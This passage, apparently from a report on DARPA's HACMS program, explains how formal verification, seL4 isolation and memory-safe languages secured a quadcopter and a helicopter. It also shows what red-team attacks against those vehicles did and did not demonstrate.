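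To rule out such errors, Fernandez wrote a mathematical version of the generator in Isabelle/HOL. This function takes an architecture and produces both a capDL description and a policy, and he proved that the description never exceeds the policy. He did not verify the actual generator, which is a separate program. Instead, each time it runs, it also produces a small proof that its output equals the function's. A mistake in the actual generator would make this proof fail. This technique, called translation validation, is usually much easier than verifying the generator itself.

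The check doesn't detect missing capabilities, but a missing capability can only reduce what a component can do, and ordinary testing would reveal that something doesn't work.

The initializer is a sensitive part of the chain because it starts with access to all available memory. It runs at the highest priority, so no component can interrupt it, and it suspends itself permanently when it finishes. The remaining threads hold no capability that could wake it or reach its leftover authority. They also cannot modify the stores that hold the components' capabilities, so the distribution of capabilities at startup stays fixed for the rest of the flight. According to *capDL Loader*, seL4's documentation of the current initializer, the initializer's developers proved that it creates only the listed objects and capabilities, apart from its own inert leftovers. They proved this for a model of the initializer,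 not for its C code.

The glue code proof shows that a call to the generated function has the same effect as a direct call to the function in the other component. Engineers can therefore reason about a remote call as if both components were one program. So far the proof covers only remote procedure calls that carry simple data, though events and shared memory need hardly any glue code.

Trusted Build, at the top of the chain, is mostly unverified. If it translated the AADL model incorrectly, CAmkES and seL4 would enforce the wrong architecture. Cofer and colleagues say only that the air team verified the communication code used with seL4.

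The flight computers didn't run seL4. The quadcopter's used eChronos, a small real-time operating system that the Data61 group had formally verified. The helicopter's hardware required VxWorks, a commercial system without such a proof. The team accepted this because the flight computer communicated with the outside world only through the mission computer. On the helicopter, the proof of isolation therefore covers only the mission computer, and an error in one flight task could still affect another.

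### Four properties of the quadcopter's mission computer

The quadcopter's mission computer is a separate board mounted on top of a commercial airframe, the IRIS+ from 3D Robotics. In the simplified version of its software that Klein and colleagues describe, commands pass from a radio component through a cryptography component to the CAN bus, as in the authenticated-command example, but here by way of a CAN driver. A virtual machine, a program that imitates a whole computer, runs Linux with the camera software and the WiFi link. The cryptography component is connected to the radio component, the CAN driver and the virtual machine, which are not connected to one another.

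The designers assumed that an attacker might already control the camera, its drivers, the old payload software and all outside communication. They also assumed that nobody can break the encryption, and they excluded radio jamming. Under these assumptions, they wanted four properties:

1. *The flight computer receives only authenticated commands from the ground station.* The CAN driver takes messages only from the cryptography component, which forwards them only after checking them. In the authenticated-command example, the proof failed once the camera software could write to the bus. Here, the Linux machine holds no capability to the CAN driver, and by authority confinement it can never get one.
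2. *The cryptographic keys do not leak.* No other component has access to the memory that contains them. The channel between Linux and the cryptography component carries messages and gives neither side access to the other's memory. The cryptography component could still put a key in a message, so its own code must not do this.
3. *The flight computer receives no additional messages.* No other component on the mission computer has a path to the CAN driver. The cryptography component must also refrain from making up commands, a fault that Resolute's second rule about decrypted messages would have missed.
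4. *Payload software cannot influence how the vehicle flies.* Linux can send its data only to the cryptography component, which forwards it to the ground station. That component must keep the data off the path to the flight computer. The flight software has a processor of its own, so a runaway program in Linux cannot slow it down.

Each property combines a fact about the graph, which a tool can check, with a requirement on the cryptography component. The argument does not depend on how Linux, the camera software or the radio component behaves. An attacker who took over the radio component could discard or corrupt messages, but corrupted ones would fail authentication.

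The CAN driver belongs in the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, although Klein and colleagues call the cryptography component the only trusted one. The driver handles every command after the authentication check, so if it altered commands or sent commands of its own, the quadcopter would lose properties 1 and 3. An outsider has little chance of causing this, because the commands that reach the driver have already passed the check, but an ordinary bug could. The trusted code on this computer is still only a kernel and a few small components, instead of a whole Linux system.

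### Retrofitting the helicopter

The quadcopter's designers could rebuild almost everything, but Boeing's helicopter already had working software. The mission computer's 87,000 lines of C++ were a single application with an executable of about 80 megabytes. John Launchbury, a HACMS program manager, coined the name "seismic security retrofit" for the process of securing this software, after the practice of strengthening existing buildings against earthquakes. Boeing's engineers did most of the work, using tools and components from the other HACMS teams. Klein and colleagues present a simplified version of the process in four steps.

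The engineers first moved the whole application, along with its Linux system, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. Each virtual machine needs a monitor, a program that imitates the hardware for the guest system. In many designs, an attacker who breaks the monitor controls everything. On seL4, the monitor is a component with limited capabilities, and if it fails, only its own guest fails. This step doesn't make the aircraft safer, because all the software is still together in one place, but it makes the next step possible.

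In the second step, the engineers divided the software among separate partitions. The example has three: a Linux machine for communication with the ground station, another for camera-based navigation, and a small component without Linux that gives both access to the network. The divisions generally follow the structure of the existing software, although some parts may need a redesign. The channels between partitions should carry only what is necessary, because each one is a possible route for an attack. Smaller partitions give stronger isolation but require more communication and engineering, so the team can repeat the step until further division is no longer worthwhile.

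In the third step, the engineers rewrote the critical parts, replacing the ground-station partition with components that run directly on seL4 and handle communication, cryptography and mission management. Removing Linux from this partition eliminated a lot of code that an attacker might exploit and made the software smaller and faster. The remaining programs were small enough to check with stronger methods, from careful testing to full proof. The camera and WiFi software stayed in a Linux machine because rewriting it was not worth the effort.

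**Step 4: assess the whole.** Finally, the engineers considered what an attacker could do from each part:

| Part | Construction | Consequence if an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, cryptography and mission manager | New code in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors | Could defeat the claim about authorized commands |
| Network component | Conventional C, partly from existing libraries | Can insert or alter network packets, but encryption protects the commands |
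| Camera and WiFi software | Existing software on Linux, presumed vulnerable | Can send false data to the mission manager, which validates it |

The entry for the camera shows a limit of isolation. seL4 can ensure that the camera software affects the mission manager only through messages, but not that the messages are true. The mission manager's contract therefore can't assume anything about this input, and its guarantee has to hold for every message a hostile camera could send. The retrofit reduced the engineer's problem from working out what the camera software might do to the entire computer to checking how one program handles one kind of message. The red team later tested this boundary during a flight, starting with full control of the camera's Linux system.

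The work took all three phases of the program. In Phase 1, the team carried out step 1 and modeled the mission computer's architecture in AADL. *SMACCM*, the project page of Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, lists an October 2015 video of the helicopter flying with seL4 on board. In Phase 2, the team rewrote part of the mission software in Ivory and added components for authentication and for the levels of control in STANAG 4586. It also produced a more detailed AADL model, from which Trusted Build generated code for the mission computer.

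Phase 3 moved on to the flight computer, whose software had originally run in one fixed loop, 50 times a second. During the program Boeing moved this software to VxWorks, which roughly doubled it to 40,000 lines. The team modeled the software's architecture in AADL and rewrote the input and output components and the outer control loop in Ivory. This work improved some components, but the flight computer still ran VxWorks, so no verified kernel separated them.

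Andronick (2019) reports in *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)* that HACMS researchers extended the approach beyond aircraft, re-architecting an autonomous US Army truck to run on seL4. She considers such retrofits a key step in moving the kernel from research to industry.

### Claims that the architecture cannot enforce

Klein and colleagues limit their method to security properties that the component architecture can enforce, perhaps with the help of a few small trusted components. One way to identify these properties is to imagine keeping the architecture and all its capabilities but replacing every component outside a short trusted list with the worst software an attacker could write. If a property still holds, the architecture enforces it. The quadcopter's property about authenticated commands passes this test, because hostile software in the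 Linux machine could ruin the video but could not send anything to the flight computer.

Isolation alone can't guarantee that a quadcopter choosing its own landing place from camera images never lands on a person. It can ensure that only the landing software issues landing commands, and that the WiFi software can't alter the images before they reach it. But if the landing software mistakes a crowd for bare ground, it sends a correctly formatted command along a declared connection that it is authorized to use. The quadcopter then descends on the crowd, even though all the seL4 theorems still hold.

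In the thought experiment, this claim fails if the landing software is hostile, so that software must be added to the trusted list. The camera, its driver and the image processing must be added too, because false images could also cause a bad landing. The list now includes most of the code that isolation was supposed to exclude, and engineers must show that all of it works correctly. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the returns diminish when a property depends on too many trusted components or on very large ones.

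They expect the same when the architecture changes while the system is running. The quadcopter's components and connections are fixed at startup, so a single check of the graph covers the whole flight. A vehicle that loaded new software in flight and connected it to existing components would need a new argument after each change.

To widen the method's reach, Klein and colleagues propose a library of verified building blocks, such as input and output filters, key storage and runtime monitors. A designer could then place a small trusted component next to a large untrusted one. If a claim depended on several of these blocks, engineers would also have to prove that the blocks work correctly together. The researchers expect the main difficulties to be concurrency, communication protocols and information flow through trusted components.

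## Software components built to be correct

Isolation leaves a short list of components whose own code has to be right, such as the quadcopter's cryptography component. Premise 2, that each component meets its contract, is about this code. Accounts of HACMS describe many components as "correct" or "verified", but these words cover three claims of very different strength. The mission computer in the drone example, which cuts every altitude request down to 100 meters, illustrates them:

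- *Memory safety.* The program never reads or writes outside its own memory, so an attacker cannot send an overlong message that overwrites its code. The program might still let through a request for 150 meters.
- *Functional correctness.* The program's output matches a specification for every input. A proof of this rules out the 150 meters, provided that somebody wrote the limit into the specification.
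- *A physical property.* The vehicle, moving under the program's control, never does a certain thing, such as climbing above 105 meters. The proof needs a model of how the vehicle moves as well as of the program.

Stronger claims take much more work to prove. Fisher and colleagues report that type systems, which can establish memory safety, scale to as much code as people can write. Interactive proofs of functional correctness need PhD-level expertise, and in 2017 the largest covered programs of roughly 100,000 lines. The HACMS teams therefore settled for memory safety in most of their new code and proved stronger properties for a few components.

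| Component | Strongest claim with a proof | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter flight control | Memory safety | Whether it flies the aircraft well |
| Code that connects the flight tasks | Memory safety | Whether the right tasks exchange data |
| eChronos | Functional correctness of the scheduler, on a model | Whether the C code matches the model |
| seL4 | Functional correctness | Whether the hardware works as its manual describes |
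| Helicopter geofence and on-ground check | Functional correctness | Whether the helicopter can turn back in time |
| Emergency brake monitor on ground vehicles | No collision while the vehicle is moving | Whether the sensor readings are accurate |

### Ivory

C is one of the most common languages for computers inside machines because it gives programmers close control of memory and timing. It also lets them make errors that attackers can exploit. This invented C function collects ten altitude readings:

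```c
int16_t *read_altitudes(void) {
    int16_t samples[10];
    for (int i = 0; i <= 10; i++)
        samples[i] = read_sensor();
    return samples;
}
```

The function contains two errors. C numbers the ten places in the array from 0 to 9, but the loop continues to 10 and writes an eleventh reading over whatever lies next in memory. If the readings came from a radio message, an attacker could choose what to write there. The function also returns the address of `samples`, which is in temporary memory that the function releases when it ends. Other functions will reuse that memory, and the caller may then read their data as altitudes. A C compiler may warn about such errors but can still produce an executable program.

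Galois designed the Ivory language to rule out out-of-bounds array accesses and pointers to a function's temporary memory after the function returns. Programmers write Ivory inside Haskell, a general-purpose language with a strict type system, and Ivory's compiler translates it into C. An Ivory array's type includes its length, and an index into a ten-element array can only hold the numbers 0 to 9. The type of a reference, Ivory's version of a pointer, includes whether it points to global memory or to a function's temporary memory. A function that returns a reference to its own temporary memory fails the type check before the compiler generates any C.

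Ivory also has no null pointers, no pointer arithmetic and no way to request extra memory while the program runs. Programmers can convert a number to another type only if the new type can hold every possible value or they supply a default for values that don't fit. Languages such as Rust offer similar protection, but Galois wanted to use Haskell to generate repetitive code. For example, the quadcopter estimates its motion from noisy sensors using extended Kalman filters. Programmers wrote these as matrix operations, and according to Cofer and colleagues, the generated C was nearly identical to loops an expert had unrolled by hand.

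The type checker cannot catch every error. For example, it would pass a Kalman filter with a plus sign in place of a minus. Ivory automatically inserts checks for arithmetic overflow and division by zero, and programmers can write a small contract for a function by stating assumptions about its arguments and requirements on its result. Rockwell Collins reports that the team used these checks in testing and to help with static analysis and model checking of the generated C.

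The air team rewrote all the quadcopter's flight control functions in Ivory. At the end of Phase 1, the aircraft could stabilize itself, hold its altitude and direction, and perform about 80% of the original navigation between GPS waypoints. The evidence that it did these things well came from testing, as did the evidence for the Little Bird's outer control loop, which the team rewrote in Phase 3. The safety pilot noticed no difference in the helicopter's handling during the Phase 2 flight test, but that test came before the rewrite. Cofer and colleagues say only that flight tests over the whole program showed no loss of function or real-time performance.

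### Tower

Ivory protects the code inside a task, but tasks also need code to exchange data. Galois first wrote that code in C, so Ivory's checks did not cover it, and it worked with only one operating system. Galois then built Tower, an extension of Ivory in which programmers declare tasks and the channels between them. Tower took about four engineer-months and 3,000 lines of Haskell.

Rockwell Collins gives the example of a blinking light. One task wakes every 100 milliseconds and sends true or false into a channel. A second task receives the value and turns the light on or off. The programmer writes no locks or queues, because Tower generates them. Each channel also has a type, so a task cannot send an altitude to a task that expects true or false.

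Tower can use the same description to generate an AADL model for AGREE and Resolute and code for either eChronos or FreeRTOS, an open-source operating system. This helps with premise 4 because adding a channel to the description changes both the code and the model. However, if a programmer connects the wrong tasks, both will contain the same mistake. Tasks and channels cannot change during flight, so engineers can calculate memory requirements and check the schedule before flight.

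### eChronos and other system software

The quadcopter's flight computer is a microcontroller that lacks the hardware seL4 uses to keep programs out of each other's memory. Its operating system, eChronos, works more like a library. It switches between tasks and gives them signals and locks to coordinate their work.

The Data61 group used a model checker to verify that the C code of eChronos never does anything that the C language leaves undefined, such as following an invalid pointer. It also proved that, in a detailed model of the system, the running task is always the highest-priority task ready to run. This is difficult because an interrupt can make a more urgent task ready at almost any moment, so the model has to interleave the tasks, the scheduler and the interrupt handlers in every way the hardware allows. The scheduling proof covers the model, not the C code, so both checks could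 miss a coding error that selects the wrong task without causing undefined behavior.

Both results assume that the tasks are memory-safe, since a stray write from any of them could corrupt the scheduler's data. Premise 3 therefore depends on premise 2 on this computer, where Ivory provides the protection against stray writes that seL4 provides on the mission computer. The proofs about CAmkES glue code similarly assume that the components on both sides do not interfere with the glue code's data. These proofs do not apply when a component communicates with a Linux machine, so the trusted side must then check every message.

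The group used a tool called Termite to generate drivers for three kinds of serial connection on the mission computer. Termite treats driver design as a game between the driver and its environment, which consists of the device and the operating system. A strategy that always wins for the driver is a correct driver, relative to the specifications of the device and the operating system. Termite could not generate the code that manages devices' direct access to memory, so programmers wrote that code by hand.

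The group also developed Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C together with a proof that the C matches the source program. The group used Cogent to prove two key operations of the BilbyFs file system functionally correct. Rockwell Collins estimates that Cogent reduced the verification effort by a third to a half.

### CompCert

Ivory, Tower, Termite and Cogent all produce C, which a compiler must still translate for the processor. An error in the compiler can make a program misbehave even if its source code is correct. CompCert, which Xavier Leroy wrote at the French research institute INRIA, has a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces is equivalent to the C source. CompCert and seL4 helped persuade DARPA that HACMS could succeed.

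CompCert and its proof total 42,000 lines and took three person-years, compared with thirteen for the design, code and proof of seL4. Fisher and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. It is easy to state what a correct compiler does, whereas a kernel's specification is long. A compiler also consists of separate passes, more than ten in CompCert, that can each have their own proof, while microkernels do not divide up in this way. This suggests that compositional proof saves the most work when the design is already modular.

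Code compiled with CompCert ran 7% slower than code compiled with the standard compiler gcc at gcc's first level of optimization, and 12% slower than at its second. The proof did not originally cover every part of CompCert, and testers found bugs in the unproved parts. seL4 does not need CompCert because its own proof extends to the machine code.

### Three properties of the whole quadcopter

At the end of Phase 1, the air team had proved three security properties of the quadcopter's software as a whole:

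1. It is memory-safe.
2. It drops every message that is malformed or lacks authentication.
3. "[A]ny authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter", as Fisher and colleagues put it, "will eventually be acted upon by the motor controller".

The third property is needed because a quadcopter that ignored all messages would satisfy the second. Fisher and colleagues point out that an attacker can still jam the radio, since the third property covers only messages that reach the aircraft. The word "eventually" sets no deadline, so a quadcopter that obeyed a landing order an hour late would satisfy the property. The property also does not require the motor controller to take the right action.

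The team had proof of memory safety for all of the quadcopter's software only in Phase 1, because no such proof existed for the Linux system it added in Phase 2.

### The geofence

The geofence limits where the aircraft may fly, which none of the three properties covers. The air team added it to both aircraft in Phase 3, and it overrides other software. Fisher and colleagues report that the Little Bird's geofence and the software that determines whether the helicopter is on the ground have "been proved to be functionally correct" and that seL4 protects both from tampering.

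A geofence is a good candidate for this kind of proof because it is much smaller than the software it overrides. The proof shows only that the geofence issues the commands its specification requires. For the helicopter to stay inside the boundary, the specification must also call for the turn early enough for the current speed and wind, the position estimate must be accurate, and the flight computer must carry out the command. A proof that covered these conditions would need a model of the helicopter's motion.

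### A proof about a moving robot

A group at Carnegie Mellon University produced a proof of this kind for ground vehicles. Franchetti, Low and colleagues, in *High-Assurance SPIRAL*, start with a model of a robot on flat ground that measures its distance from an obstacle at least every ε seconds. After each measurement, it chooses an acceleration and a curve, which it keeps until the next one. It may always brake as hard as possible, and it may remain still if it has already stopped. It may choose any other acceleration and curve that it is physically capable of only if its distance d from the obstacle satisfies:

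d > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking rate, A its maximum acceleration and V the maximum speed of the obstacle. The term v²/(2b) is the robot's braking distance, and Vv/b is how far the obstacle can travel while the robot brakes. The remaining term covers the delay before the next decision, when the robot and the obstacle may approach each other while the robot speeds up, so that it then needs longer to stop.

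Suppose the robot moves at 2 meters per second, brakes at 2 meters per second squared, accelerates at up to 1 meter per second squared and decides every 0.1 seconds. If the obstacle moves at up to 1 meter per second, the three terms are 1, 1 and 0.46 meters, so the robot must brake unless it has more than 2.46 meters of space.

The theorem is that a robot that follows these rules never collides with the obstacle while the robot is moving, however long it drives. The theorem assumes that the robot starts at rest, that its engine and brakes work, and that the obstacle never exceeds V. Within that speed limit, the obstacle may move in any way, even changing direction instantly, so it may run into the robot after the robot has stopped. The model treats both as points, so engineers have to add the vehicle's size to the distance.

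The group proved the theorem with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for programs that interact with continuous motion. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used the same prover in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* to prove that a simulated highway car with a neural network controller avoids collisions.

### From the theorem to code on the robot

The software that steers a real robot is usually far more complicated than the three options in the model. A method called ModelPlex makes it unnecessary to verify that software. It uses the proof to derive a condition that a monitor can evaluate whenever the controller makes a decision. The monitor checks that the model allows the decision and that the measured speed of the obstacle is at most V. If either check fails, the robot brakes. The theorem then holds however many errors the controller contains, provided that the monitor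 and brakes work and that the robot moves as the model predicts.

A tool called SPIRAL turns the monitor's condition into C code in small rewriting steps that each preserve the mathematical meaning. The proof uses exact real numbers, but computers round them, and rounding could make an unsafe distance look sufficient. SPIRAL therefore represents each number by a lower bound, rounded down, and an upper bound, rounded up. The program returns true or false only if the bounds settle the question, and otherwise returns "unknown". The check takes about 100 processor cycles, less than 30 billionths of a second on the group's desktop processor.

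The guarantee for the C code holds only if SPIRAL implements its rewriting rules correctly. Franchetti and colleagues suggest using CompCert to compile the C code to machine code, though CompCert would need to support the processor's vector instructions to preserve the code's full speed. VeriPhy, a later tool, produces a chain of formal proofs from the KeYmaera X model to the machine-level program. *A Formal Safety Net* (2019) applied VeriPhy to realistic models in simulation, after an earlier test on a slow robot that moved in a straight line. Some of VeriPhy's guarantees do not hold if sensors or actuators are faulty or if the physical conditions differ from those in the model.

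### False sensor readings

At the end of Phases 1 and 2, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated the monitor on an American-built car and on the LandShark, a small remote-controlled military robot. The LandShark stopped in front of an obstacle that its operator was trying to hit. An attacker then sent it false GPS signals that placed it somewhere else, and it ran over a traffic cone. The theorem and the code were unaffected, but the monitor received the wrong distance, which violated premise 5.

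To fix this, the group compared the GPS signal with the wheel encoders, which measure how far the wheels have turned. When the average difference between the two exceeded a threshold, the LandShark made an emergency stop, and it no longer hit the obstacle. An attacker now had to falsify both measurements consistently.

Small errors take longer to detect. In a separate experiment with the university's CoBot robots, researchers made one of four wheel encoders report too little movement. A statistical test that compared the encoder readings with the robot's estimated position detected a 50% error in 2.8 seconds, a 10% error in about 50 seconds and a 5% error in more than six minutes.

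The group also developed a method that tracks every position and speed the vehicle could have. Suppose a car passes a known point at 10 meters per second and can speed up or slow down by at most 3 meters per second each second. One second later, it must be between 8.5 and 11.5 meters past the point. If a GPS receiver with a maximum error of 2 meters reads 40 meters, no position fits both the reading and that range, so the software detects an attack. If the false reading is 12 meters, any position between 10 and 11.5 meters fits both, so the attack goes unnoticed even if the car is really at 9 meters.

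Franchetti and colleagues proved that this method never raises a false alarm as long as the limits on acceleration and sensor error are right. They also proved that no other method with that property and the same information can detect an attack that this one misses. Some attacks remain undetectable even with otherwise perfect sensors. For example, an attacker who controls all the sensors can make them report a trip that is physically possible but false.

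More varied sensors make such a deception harder. The group estimated a car's speed from sound recorded by several microphones. It also compared the picture from the LandShark's movable camera with a drawing of what the camera should see if its reported angles were right.

### The Army truck

Carnegie Mellon University's final report on the project, *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017), lists five vehicles on which the group deployed its technology: the LandShark, the car, the quadcopter, the Little Bird and a self-driving Army truck. In the last phase, HRL Laboratories and Boeing used KeYmaera X and SPIRAL themselves to prove algorithms and generate code.

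HRL led the team that worked on the truck. According to Trustworthy Systems, the team aimed to create tools that would let people who are not experts in formal methods build software that combines parts of different assurance levels. The tools generate much of the high-assurance code and protect it from the rest of the code. The team tried them on a small Army research robot, the GVR-Bot, and on a Heavy Equipment Transporter fitted with the Army's kit for autonomous driving. Trustworthy Systems' *Starting 2017 off strong* (2017) reports that the GVR-Bot, like the truck, ran on seL4 by the end of the program.

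The collision theorem would need new work before it applied to such a truck. A loaded transporter brakes more slowly than an empty one, and more slowly still downhill, so a value of b measured on flat ground with an empty trailer would make the required distance too short.

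## The red-team attacks and what they showed

The proofs about the HACMS vehicles do not cover everything. For example, most of Trusted Build is unverified, and some of the drivers are ordinary C. An error in any unverified part could let an attacker in without contradicting any theorem. The red team looked for such errors by attacking the finished vehicles.

### The protocol

The red team started with six weeks of unrestricted access to the unmodified vehicles, including their documentation and source code. According to Fisher and colleagues, the researchers then had 16 months to deliver the first re-engineered quadcopter, and the red team had another six weeks to attack it. After each phase, the red team judged whether a vehicle still did its job and how hard it was to trigger a vulnerability.

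These attackers had far more help than real ones could expect. They also received the architecture models, the analysis results and the compiled programs, and Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they took part in design meetings. Cofer and colleagues call them "friendly adversaries", who reported problems so that the next version could fix them.

The rules excluded attacks on the hardware and attacks that required physical access. In the first phase, the red team had to disrupt the quadcopter over the air. In later phases, it could also start from noncritical components on board, as if it had already broken into them.

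### The original vehicles

The red team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle in the program. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then took over flying the aircraft. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer cared more about ensuring that somebody could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out.

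The Little Bird withstood the red team for less than an hour. Cofer and colleagues attribute this to configuration and memory problems involving third-party components. DARPA's case study says Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks. It also says the red team moved from the first computer it entered to the flight computer. Klein and colleagues write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that by then the red team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

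Rockwell Collins says that the helicopter's authentication component was partly a response to this assessment. The assessment also showed that the aircraft needed a limit on the number of level 2 ground stations, which receive its data directly. Otherwise, an attacker could use up all the aircraft's radio capacity.

### Results of the three phases

After Phase 1, the red team spent its six weeks attacking the quadcopter and did not get in. A penetration-testing expert at DARPA said it was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". The helicopter had much less to test, because its original software still ran in a single virtual machine on seL4.

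The most informative trial came in Phase 2, when the red team attacked by radio and also received root access to the Linux partition, which let it run any program there with administrator privileges. After six weeks, it had not broken into either aircraft remotely, escaped from the partition, or disrupted anything outside it. During one test flight, an attack from the partition destroyed the quadcopter's camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

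Root access makes this a severe test because the attackers could skip finding a first way in, the step that normally takes the most luck. They also wrote and ran hostile code, so the test corresponds closely to seL4's integrity contract, which is supposed to hold whatever code a component runs.

The helicopter flew with its Phase 2 software on July 21 and 24, 2015, about 18 months earlier than planned. Rockwell Collins describes these flights as a way to reduce risk before the final demonstration. They showed that the aircraft still flew as expected, but did not include an attack.

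After the final phase, the red team again found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts. In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, it called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" and wrote that even systems hardened for service in the field seldom do as well. It reported "no memory corruption failures, mathematical operation faults, or security isolation compromises" in the formally verified components it assessed in that phase.

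### The flight of February 9, 2017

The final helicopter demonstration took place at Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona. The plan called for two attacks and two flights, the first flight with the original software and the second with the HACMS software.

The first attack came from a maintenance device in the USB socket that normally holds the data logger's storage drive. The red team had built the device and the virus it carried. On the original software, the virus spread from the data logger and made the helicopter stow its camera, which ended the mission. On the HACMS software, seL4 confined the virus to the data logger's partition, and the camera kept working.

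The second attack simulated a supplier who had hidden malicious code in the camera software. The helicopter can circle the spot on the ground where its camera is pointed. Boeing changed its own camera code to report a false spot, on a mountain just outside the permitted area. As the helicopter approached the boundary, the geofence took over and ordered it to hold its position. The geofence was also designed to reject any route the operator uploaded that crossed the boundary.

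Isolation did not stop the second attack because the false location arrived over a declared connection. The camera software was supposed to send the mission software the location to circle. The geofence stopped the helicopter because it checked the aircraft's own position and speed. It would not have blocked a false location inside the permitted area, so malware in the camera could still have controlled where the helicopter circled within the fence.

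Two months later, the air team gave a similar demonstration with the quadcopter in Sterling, Virginia. In both halves of the demonstration, the attackers entered the camera's Linux system through its WiFi link. In the first half, the quadcopter ran an unverified version of its software that contained a vulnerability. The attackers replaced the encryption keys, cut off the ground station and landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". In the second half, with the verified version, they could not reach the keys. They overloaded Linux until it crashed, but the operator restarted it over the secure link within seconds, and the quadcopter landed where it was supposed to.

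### Where the accounts differ

DARPA's later case study gives a more dramatic version of these events than the engineers do.

| | Engineers' accounts | DARPA's case study |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots on the 2017 flight | A safety pilot, who touched no controls | Two test pilots "at the controls" |
| Attack on that flight | A prepared virus and a false camera target | The red team tries to break out of the camera partition |
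| Quadcopter code | About 80,000 lines of high-assurance code after Phase 1; by the end, nearly all new except the Linux system | About 80,000 of 100,000 lines rewritten |

The number of pilots may be a misunderstanding, since the helicopter has room for two. It matters mainly because DARPA uses the pilots as evidence, saying its team was so confident in the software that it was willing to risk the pilots' lives. Klein and colleagues similarly treat the decision to attack a helicopter with a person on board as a sign that something had changed dramatically.

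Rockwell Collins explains that the safety pilot can switch off the autonomous system at any time, which keeps the flight safe whatever happens to the mission computer's software. The plan for the same day also included a flight in which the virus was expected to succeed, so the pilot's presence does not show how much anybody trusted the HACMS software.

The engineers' accounts of the attack also differ. Klein and colleagues say that the red team had root access to the helicopter's camera system for the in-flight attack, whereas Rockwell Collins says that Boeing wrote the false camera target itself. Rockwell Collins' account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and comes from the report on the contract, in which Boeing took part. If it is right, the flight was a rehearsed demonstration of two known attacks. The evidence about attackers who could choose their own methods comes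 from the six-week trials.

The dispute about lines of code is partly about what to count. Cofer and colleagues say that HACMS software made up all of the final quadcopter's software and most of the helicopter's. But the quadcopter's radio and CAN drivers were handwritten C, and its camera ran on an ordinary Linux system. On the helicopter, the camera software, the data recorder and the inner control loop, which keeps the aircraft stable, were largely existing code. Most of the new code was proved to be memory-safe but not proved correct.

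### The DEF CON challenge

On August 6, 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to attack it. Air Force Magazine reports that this was the first time the agency had opened it to everyone, and that nobody succeeded. Flight safety rules kept the quadcopter from flying during the event. Participants could break into the camera software, as the red team had done, but could not get from there to the flight controls. On the seL4 mailing list, Gernot (2021) announced that the kernel had "defeated the hackers comprehensively".

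The event was a much weaker test than the red team's trials, because someone who first saw the quadcopter that morning had little chance of finding a flaw that a professional team had missed with six weeks and all the documents. Neither the magazine nor the announcement reports how many people tried or how long each spent. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace introduced the technology in a 25-minute talk, listed as "Steal This Drone" by Aerospace Village, which organized the aviation part of the convention. The event did bring in attackers who had not worked with the builders, but the open-source release of the quadcopter's code had already given outsiders a chance to look for flaws.

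### From failed attacks to a guarantee

The attacks may have failed because the composed guarantee holds, because the attackers lacked skill or time, or because the rules put the remaining flaws off limits.

The attacks on the unmodified vehicles mostly rule out the first explanation, that the red team would have failed against any helicopter. The team could take over the unmodified Little Bird in an hour, so it was clearly able to exploit ordinary flaws. Its failure against the new software is therefore evidence that the software was more secure.

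The baseline is less useful for explaining why the attacks failed. The original quadcopter did not encrypt its communications, so conventional encryption and authentication alone would have stopped some of the attacks on it. The new vehicles had authentication, isolated partitions, memory-safe code and a new architecture all at once. To measure what the formal methods added, DARPA would have had to run the same six weeks of attacks on a third group of vehicles, secured by good engineers with conventional tools. The quadcopter demonstration in April 2017 came closer to this comparison, because both versions of the software were the team's own. However, the unverified version was known to contain a vulnerability, so its defeat is not evidence of how often conventional engineers leave such vulnerabilities.

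The six-week trials are strong evidence that the vehicles no longer had flaws like those in the originals, but weak evidence about flaws that are hard to find. Suppose that a flaw remains and that the red team has the same chance of finding it in each week of work. If the team would need one week on average to find it, the chance that the flaw survives six weeks is e⁻⁶, about 1 in 400. If the team would need a year on average, the chance is e^(−6/52), about 89%. A government with ten such teams working for a year would almost certainly find the harder flaw.

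The software changed between the trials held after each of the three phases, so the 18 weeks of trials did not all test the same system. Phase 2 added the quadcopter's mission computer and its Linux system, and Phase 3 added the geofence and moved the flight computer to eChronos. The red team could attack each new part only in the trials held after it was added.

The red team knew the design, which made each week of attack more productive. But the builders fixed the problems it reported, so by the end the vehicles had been adapted to the skills of these particular attackers. A new team of equal skill might have found other problems.

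Still, the attacks tested what the proofs could not, because they ran against the finished image on the real computer. They therefore exercised the unverified build tools, the handwritten drivers and the actual configuration. Premises 2 to 4 depend on these parts, which the team had only partly proved correct. Klein and colleagues say that one purpose of the attacks was to reveal missed assumptions and problems at the interfaces between components. The red team did not escape from the Linux partition in six weeks, which is good evidence that nobody had left an obvious channel open.

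### "Mathematically guaranteed"

DARPA's case study says that the hackers in the helicopter's camera partition were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck", and that they did. It also says that nobody has successfully hacked the system "to this day".

The first statement goes beyond what was proved. In 2018, Klein and colleagues listed the processors for which the seL4 proofs were current. The full set of proofs covered ARMv7, and there was a proof of functional correctness for ARMv7 with virtual machine support. The Little Bird's mission computer used an Intel Core i7. Its kernel shared a design with the verified one, but the proofs did not apply to it. The red team's failure to escape is therefore a large part of the evidence for isolation on the helicopter, although DARPA presents it as confirmation of something already proved.

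Even a complete proof of the kernel for the right processor would not extend to the whole vehicle. Klein and colleagues say that "the tools do not yet provide an overall proof of system security", and that the link between their theorems and the high-level security analysis remains informal. They expect that more work could produce such a proof. Fisher and colleagues, two of whom worked at DARPA, also warn that results from formal methods apply only if the assumptions behind them are satisfied.

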